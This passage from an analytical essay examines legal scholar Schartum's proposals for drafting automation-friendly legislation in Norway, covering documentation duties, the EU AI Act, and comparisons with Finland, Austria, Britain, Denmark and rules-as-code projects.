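In its answer, Juristforbundet calls for lawyers to take part throughout development and for independent checks of whole systems, because complaints in individual cases may not reveal mass errors in time. The union also asks the ministry to consider requiring a regulation for each field, such as disability benefit, before an agency may automate it. That would subject the legal choices to public consultation, which Schartum had called impractical for code. The two positions can be reconciled if the agency consults on the rules in ordinary language before programming them.

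Section 13 does not specify the form of the published documentation either. Juristforbundet proposes that it should identify the legal sources, the interpretations, the limits of any discretion and the data used, clearly enough for a person without technical training to reconstruct the system's logic. It would allow exceptions for the code itself and exact threshold values, but only rarely. This would require more than a summary of the main choices, but would be easier to read than pseudocode. The union also says that automated decisions need to show more clearly what determined the outcome, and cites two of the Ombud's cases as evidence that this is a persistent problem at Nav.

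### The AI Act and other countries

The EU's AI Act will probably add little for systems like those Schartum describes. It defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to produce an output. According to the preamble, the definition should not cover systems based on rules defined only by people to carry out operations automatically. A program that tests the conditions for cash-for-care benefit in a fixed order fits this exclusion well. The boundary is less clear for systems that draw conclusions from encoded knowledge, since this counts as a form of inference under the preamble. The rule engines Schartum mentions only translate a specification into code, so using one would not seem to turn a fixed-rule program into AI.

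Norway has to implement the AI Act through a law of its own. Juristforbundet said in October 2025 that the proposal was out for consultation, and in August 2026 Aardal (2026) was still urging municipalities to prepare for the law in *Kommunene må forberede seg til KI-loven nå*. The new Public Administration Act will probably matter more for most existing decision systems.

Finland has gone further in regulating how statutes are turned into automated systems. Since 2023, Finnish authorities have been able to decide suitable cases automatically, but only using processing rules that people have drawn up in advance from the applicable law. An authority must also make a formal decision before it puts an automated process into use. This resembles Schartum's idea that adopting the rules is a legal act, although the Finnish decision covers a whole process and not each doubtful question within it.

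Austria has been more permissive about technology. *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the lower house voted on 23 September 2026 to let authorities issue fully automated written decisions, using either fixed rules or AI. Until then, a human had to approve every such decision.

In Britain, the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. This makes the decisions valid but does not settle what kind of legal act the programming is. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the UK's version of Article 22 to permit more solely automated decisions, subject to safeguards. Central government departments publish records of their algorithmic tools under a common transparency standard. These records describe what a tool does and why a department uses it, which is much less than the full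 legal content that § 13 covers.

### How far Schartum influenced the law

Schartum's clearest link to legislation is his work on the committee that proposed a new act on public documentation and archives (Reusch, Andersen and colleagues, 2019, in *NOU 2019*). § 10 of the draft act includes a special duty to document the automated application of law, according to *Overlevering av NOU 2019* (2019), the presentation that accompanied the committee's report. Schartum was one of eight members, so he took part in making the proposal but did not necessarily originate it.

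The connection with the Public Administration Act is looser. A separate committee had prepared the first draft, and the summary from the Norwegian government (Regjeringen) shows that the committee already wanted publicly available documentation of a system's legal content. At a May 2019 seminar on the two drafts, Schartum said in *Lovregulering av offentlig digital forvaltning* (2019) that the law could regulate how agencies develop their systems, what the systems contain and how agencies use them. The committee's chair, Inge Lorange Backer, also spoke there. Section 11 of the final act allows the government to issue regulations on the same three matters.

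The overlap is close, but these documents do not attribute the provisions to Schartum. The duty to document a system's rules also had a precedent in the old Personal Data Act, which the drafters could have drawn on without him.

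## Writing legislation that can be automated

Developers face many unclear legal questions partly because parliament often writes statutes as if an official would consider each case, even when everyone expects a computer to do it. Schartum argued in 2016 that legislators who want automated decisions should settle more of these questions themselves.

### Automation-friendly, digitalisation-conscious or written as code

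Automation-friendly legislation, the subject of Bing's 1977 article, is easy to program. In his 2025 article in Lov&Data, Schartum explains that a computer must be able to carry out the operations the rules require, and that the necessary information must exist as machine-readable data. Statutes meet these conditions to varying degrees. In an early example from the late 1950s, West Germany made the amounts in its tax legislation divisible by 12, which made monthly sums easier to calculate.

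Schartum uses the wider category of "digitalisation-conscious legislation" for laws whose drafters know what digital systems can do but do not assume that automation is preferable. For example, the Public Administration Act of 1967 now defines "document" and "in writing" to include digital forms. Officials can therefore work digitally and still decide every case themselves.

The Norwegian Digitalisation Agency, Digdir, prefers the term "digitalisation-friendly". In *Digitaliseringsvennlig regelverk*, a lecture for the agency, Slotten and Osberg define such rules as those that make the resulting processes and services easier to digitalise, and they treat automation-friendly rules as one type. Schartum's "conscious" drafter may consider the same possibilities and decide against them.

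Schartum wants both kinds of legislation to be logically strict, with concise and consistent terms, but written in ordinary language, so neither has to look like a computer program. Supporters of "rules as code" go further. In the most extreme version, as he describes it, they program the rules while preparing the law, so that its meaning is completely clear.

### Schartum's drafting advice

In his 2019 presentation, Schartum advises legislators to think of a statute as a cake recipe. The provisions should follow the order in which they will be applied, with clear cross-references where the order cannot show how they connect. Working through the steps also helps drafters notice "white spots", legal questions that the decision-maker must answer but the statute does not. For example, the old rule on unemployment benefit did not cover claimants with income figures for only two years. A drafter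 who calculated the benefit for a few invented claimants would probably have found the gap, and could have closed it with one more sentence.

Drafters should also name every type of data that decisions will depend on, and always use the same word for it. If possible, the word should have the same meaning as in machine-readable data that public bodies already hold, such as the population register, the vehicle register or the results of earlier decisions. Drafters must make sure that the agency may lawfully use the data. Schartum often prefers to clarify a term in the preparatory works, in the comments on individual provisions, rather than in the statute.

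Some of this advice concerns only presentation, but some can change people's rights. In his 2012 manuscript, Schartum separates rewriting that keeps the substance of the rules from rewriting that changes it, for instance to allow automation. Putting provisions in the order they are used should not affect anyone's benefits, but redefining "income" to match the figures the tax administration holds may give some people more money and others less.

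Schartum also says that automation-friendly legislation is easier for people to read, because people and machines both need clear instructions on how to reach a valid and correct result. He labels this a claim and offers no data. The claim is plausible for the order of provisions and the consistent use of terms, but less so for definitions that claimants have to look up in the preparatory works, or for long lists of conditions that cover every unusual case.

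The Norwegian government seems to have made a similar assumption. In *Clear and digitalisation-friendly regulations*, part of its strategy for 2019–2025, it promised a single guide to digitalisation-friendly rules and plain legal language. The Norwegian Computing Center's *Digitization-friendly regulations* (2023) describes a project that might have produced evidence. From 2023 to 2025, the center worked with the Public Roads Administration on a chapter of the vehicle-use regulations, aiming to develop a method for rewriting and simplifying rules. The description gives the project's aims but no results. A direct test would be to have ordinary readers decide the same cases using the old and new versions of a statute, and count their mistakes.

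### Two definitions of "partner"

Schartum's main example of a rule that is hard to automate is a Welsh definition of "partner", which covers spouses, civil partners and unmarried couples who live together and "treat each other as spouses". He cites the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015, but the wording comes from the Welsh Ministers' *The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 (Registrable Interests) Regulations 2015* (2015). These regulations list the interests that the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales and the deputy commissioner have to register, including some of their partners' interests. Because the regulations cover only two office-holders, the definition doesn't need to be automated, and the example only illustrates a problem of wording. The same words would make a more interesting example in a statute on benefits.

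Schartum's rewrite keeps spouses and civil partners but replaces the test for unmarried couples. They count as partners if the national register has listed them in the same accommodation for at least two years, or if it lists them in the same accommodation and as parents of the same child. He calls the result "terrible prose (!)", which counts against his claim about readability.

Suppose a benefit is lower for people with partners. Anna and Marit moved in together ten months ago, share their money and plan to marry, but have no children. Under the Welsh wording they are partners, so Anna gets the lower rate. Under Schartum's wording she gets the higher rate for another 14 months, unless they marry first.

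Jonas and Ingrid, who have a daughter, separated last year. Jonas has moved out but hasn't reported his new address to the register. They no longer live together or treat each other as spouses, so Ingrid gets the higher rate under the Welsh wording. Under the rewrite, she gets the lower rate until the register has his new address.

The rewrite also keeps the phrase "one of a couple", which a shared address cannot prove. Two friends who have shared a flat for three years are not a couple in the ordinary sense, but a program that checks only the address would treat them as one. To exclude them, the agency would have to ask about their relationship, so the rule would no longer be fully automatic.

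The new definition does have advantages, because Ingrid can find out in advance how the agency will classify her and no official has to ask who sleeps where. Schartum wants politicians to see what automation requires before they choose a law's wording. He does not claim that his conditions would be politically acceptable.

Norway's Housing Benefit Act, as Schartum described it in 2018, gives registered facts priority over real ones. Household income includes the income of everyone registered at the address, even people who do not live there. If a grown-up son moves out without reporting it, his salary can still reduce or end his mother's housing benefit.

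People who live at the address without being registered there also count as part of the household, so an agency cannot establish the whole household from the register alone. Schartum suggests that a rule giving priority to certain data may remove many disputes about whether the data are correct, because it makes some objections legally irrelevant. For example, the mother could lose her case even if she proved that her son lives elsewhere.

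### Three ways to divide the work

In 2016, Schartum set out three models for bringing the rules in a system closer to the legislative process. They differ mainly in who settles the details and when.

Parliament could leave the statute as it is and have the agency give its interpretations formal status, document them and publish them. They would still be only the agency's view, so people could argue for another defensible reading in court. This model requires the least change to legislation and leaves room for individual cases. The new Public Administration Act's duty to publish comes closest to it.

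Schartum worries about the number of complaints. If one percent of the 1.5 million yearly decisions on housing benefit led to a complaint about the interpretation of the law built into the system, the authorities would have to answer 15,000 complaints. He assumes that this would often be undesirable and sometimes unmanageable, but he does not estimate how many people would complain. If many of the complaints were justified, the expense of handling them would also be a reason to correct the system.

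Under another model, the agency or ministry would turn the important choices into binding secondary legislation. Parliament would have to authorise this clearly and set limits. The rules could define data, specify which registers the system may use and how up to date they must be, and fill gaps in the statute. The public, or listed interested organisations, could object to the proposals. For instance, if they thought the population register recorded changes of address too slowly, they could demand a different or additional source. A ministry could make the final decision.

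This gives people a say before the system goes into use, but it makes decisions somewhat less flexible. Once only the registered address counts under a regulation, an official can no longer accept a different reading in Ingrid's case.

The third model settles most of the technical and organisational questions before parliament passes the statute. A team examines each draft rule, starting with what the politicians want to say. For a term such as "partner", it looks for a register that uses the proposed definition and has accurate, up-to-date data. If there is none, it looks for one with a different but acceptable definition. If neither exists, a new register may be needed. The team reports the consequences to the experts preparing the bill, who decide whether to keep the wording.

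Schartum developed this idea in Lov&Data in 2025. At present, work on the regulations may have to wait for the act, and work on the system may have to wait for both. He suggests developing all three in parallel, so that politicians learn about the practical effects while they can still change the rules. An act might take effect only when a suitable system is ready. He also thinks citizens should have access to systems as good as the agency's, so they can work out how the law affects them.

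Parallel development makes preparing a bill more demanding. It may also make the bill harder for parliament to amend once an agency has spent money on a system that follows the draft, a risk Schartum does not discuss in the article.

### Why politicians should choose

Schartum wants politicians to make the trade-off between fairness and efficiency because others will make it if they don't. Suppose parliament requires officials to examine how couples live, while the government demands cheap, automated processing. These goals conflict, so the project group may replace the statutory test with whatever the registers contain, and the result will probably differ from what parliament intended. In SCL, Schartum writes that Norwegian officials in several fields were amending the law to replace discretionary facts with fixed ones from machine-readable sources. He thinks such changes should be decided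 through the political process.

Politicians may decide that carefully assessing each couple is worth the money. Schartum accepts this, provided they also accept that automation may then be impossible and that cases will cost more. His argument is about who makes this choice, and it would hold even if parliament rejected every proposal for automation.

This approach depends on politicians taking an interest in the details. Schartum says that a wish to avoid minutiae should not keep them away from choices with significant legal effects. Most members of parliament will probably rely on the expert team to tell them which definitions matter. But a bill would at least have to state that people like Anna and Marit will be treated differently, and opponents could then raise this in the debate.

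### Discretion, rigidity and available data

The Norwegian Bar Association (Advokatforeningen) objects that rules suited to automation remove discretion that is valued in Norwegian law. Its 2025 address describes a Nordic tradition of legal pragmatism, in which statutes use standards such as "material delay" and leave the person applying the law to find a reasonable solution. It gives the example of sick pay during a stay outside the European Economic Area. The law used to allow a stay of "a limited period", but now allows four weeks in any twelve months, so a 29th day is not acceptable.

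A traveller whose return flight is cancelled on day 28 might have persuaded an official under the old rule, but the new one at least lets most travellers know before they book how it will apply to them. Advokatforeningen concedes that unambiguous rules may be best for rights against the state, such as social security and housing benefit. It is more concerned about fields where a decision-maker should find the reasonable solution in each case, and it expects technology to adapt to the law instead of the reverse.

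Schartum agrees with much of Advokatforeningen's position, and differs mainly in his willingness to adapt the law where parliament wants automation. He writes in Lov&Data that automation-friendly legislation is a political choice that a digital society does not require, and that lawmakers may prefer tools that help people apply discretionary rules. He thinks automation-friendly drafting is unsuitable or impossible in many fields. Political compromises can produce wording that is very hard to program, as often happens in the EU. Some statutes deal with unique circumstances for which no standard data exist, and others, such as the Contracts Act, presuppose direct dealings between people.

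Rigidity is a problem even when the original rule was sensible. Schartum warns in SCL that automated law may not reflect changes in society until somebody changes the program, which happens infrequently because large systems are complex and expensive to alter. Some people also reject automated decisions because they lose the chance to argue for individual consideration. He replies that many governments still prefer automation because it is often efficient. Efficiency does little to help a person with an unusual case, who needs a way to reach an official.

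A Norwegian act of 1992 lets public bodies depart from certain organisational rules in approved trials. In 2025, Schartum suggested extending or supplementing it to cover innovative digitalisation, including ordinary rule-based systems. Such trials might reveal some bad rules before they become permanent. Those running a trial would have to assess its effects on discrimination, openness, *rettssikkerhet* and people who cannot use digital services, and report the results for public discussion.

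Another danger is that lawmakers will fit their policy to the data they already have. Schartum's advice to match concepts with existing registers makes this more likely, although his team would begin with the policy and could recommend a new register. He acknowledges that drafting tools are not neutral, since one that makes data easy to analyse may encourage lawmakers to reuse the data. Existing systems can also influence the law. According to Advokatforeningen, after criticising Speil, Nav's sick pay system, the Ombud said that the law must be changed if Nav cannot meet the law's requirements. Advokatforeningen asks whether it should be this way.

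The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt makes a more fundamental criticism in *Code-driven Law* (2020). Her term "code-driven law" refers to legal norms that a legislator, public body or private party has expressed in computer code. Written law needs interpretation, so people can dispute what a rule means for them before a court settles it. Code fixes the meaning beforehand and applies it automatically, combining legislation, interpretation and enforcement. In her view this "freezes" the future, because programmers cannot foresee all the situations in which the rule will apply.

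Schartum can answer part of this criticism, because he keeps the statute in ordinary language and people could still dispute the agency's reading under his model of published interpretations. But a complete, register-based statute leaves less to dispute, whatever language parliament writes it in. Ingrid can argue about what it means to live together as spouses, but hardly about what the register contains. She would have to make her argument before parliament passed the act, when she may not have known that it would concern her.

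### Replacing discretion with an algorithm

Schartum does not think that a program can exercise free administrative discretion. But in his 2019 presentation, he says that fixed or learning algorithms can express procedures with a similar function, and that these may sometimes be an acceptable substitute. The legislator should first consider whether discretion is desirable and necessary. If an algorithm may replace it, the legislator should say so, decide which kind of algorithm, and set the conditions, such as review of whether decisions are lawful and a chance for the people concerned to answer the case against them.

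Suppose a university currently judges which applicants are "best suited". A fixed algorithm could award points for grades and age, and applicants could check the sum and criticise the weights. A learning algorithm could instead derive a ranking from earlier admissions. Nobody would have written the resulting rule, so applicants would find it harder to challenge, and past prejudice might affect the ranking. Schartum's conditions are therefore much easier to meet with fixed points, although he does not rule out learning algorithms.

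Van der Hilst-Ytreland, an adviser at Digdir, is more sceptical and suggests in *Automatiseringsvennlig regelverk* that artificial intelligence would give only an "illusion of discretion". Köhler-Olsen and colleagues, in their study of Nav, treat how far developers can rewrite discretionary terms as code as an open question. They add that somebody has to decide whether an agency should automate everything it can.

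### Norway, Denmark and rules as code

Digdir launched its guide to digitalisation-friendly rules in 2021. As Ikdahl and Nordrum (2024) explain in *Seminar om Automatiseringsklart lov- og regelverk og automatisert forvaltning*, drafters should follow the guide's general recommendations for all new acts and regulations, and also its special recommendations when they want automation.

The special recommendations that van der Hilst-Ytreland lists are to write detailed rules, avoid discretionary assessments, formulate conditions as logic or arithmetic, consider the available data and provide sufficient legal authority for automation. They resemble Schartum's advice, though he asks whether discretion is needed before removing it. Van der Hilst-Ytreland also says that automation-friendly rules are a means and not an end, and that lawmakers may need a flexible rule to account for special circumstances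 or reach a compromise.

The guide is not binding. In 2024 the government said it would strengthen this work and that rules and services should develop at the same time. But Schartum points out in Lov&Data that the government's general instructions for preparing legislation do not mention digitalisation as a type of measure. The official manual on drafting technique dates from 2000 and does not cover digitalisation, although the government had promised in its earlier strategy to refer to the guide in the manual. Schartum wants ministries to have permanent staff who understand technology, and cites a Swedish advisory body that studied legal questions about IT from 1994 to 2004.

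Nav also wants help from the legislator. Köhler-Olsen and colleagues found that one long-standing explanation for Nav's difficulties was that the legislation is too hard to automate. They agree that politicians and ministries must create the conditions for reliable automation, but also found problems with Nav's own methods and organisation, which better drafting would not solve.

Denmark has made more of this compulsory. Under the July 2018 guide from the Danish digitalisation agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen (2018), new legislation must be digital-ready, and ministries must assess what implementing a bill will require. They screen the bill for consequences and assess those that need closer study. They also send the bill to the agency for comment. The guide contains seven principles, including simple rules, uniform concepts and support for automatic case processing. The procedure resembles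 Schartum's plan to examine technical questions before enactment, and should at least reveal some of them in time. But a ministry that must show its bill is digital-ready may also find it harder to defend a discretionary rule.

Rules-as-code projects differ in when the code is written. Schartum mentions New Zealand's Better Rules initiative as an example of drafting legislation so that it is easy to program. In France, lawyers and programmers have used the language Catala to write code beside the articles of existing legislation, including the rules on housing benefit. This makes it easier to compare each piece of code with its legal basis, but the code comes too late to improve the original wording. Programming a draft can expose a missing condition while parliament can still add it. If parliament then enacts only the text, the courts can treat the program as one interpretation and reject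 it if it is wrong. If the code itself has legal force, parliament must also say whether the text or the code prevails when they differ.
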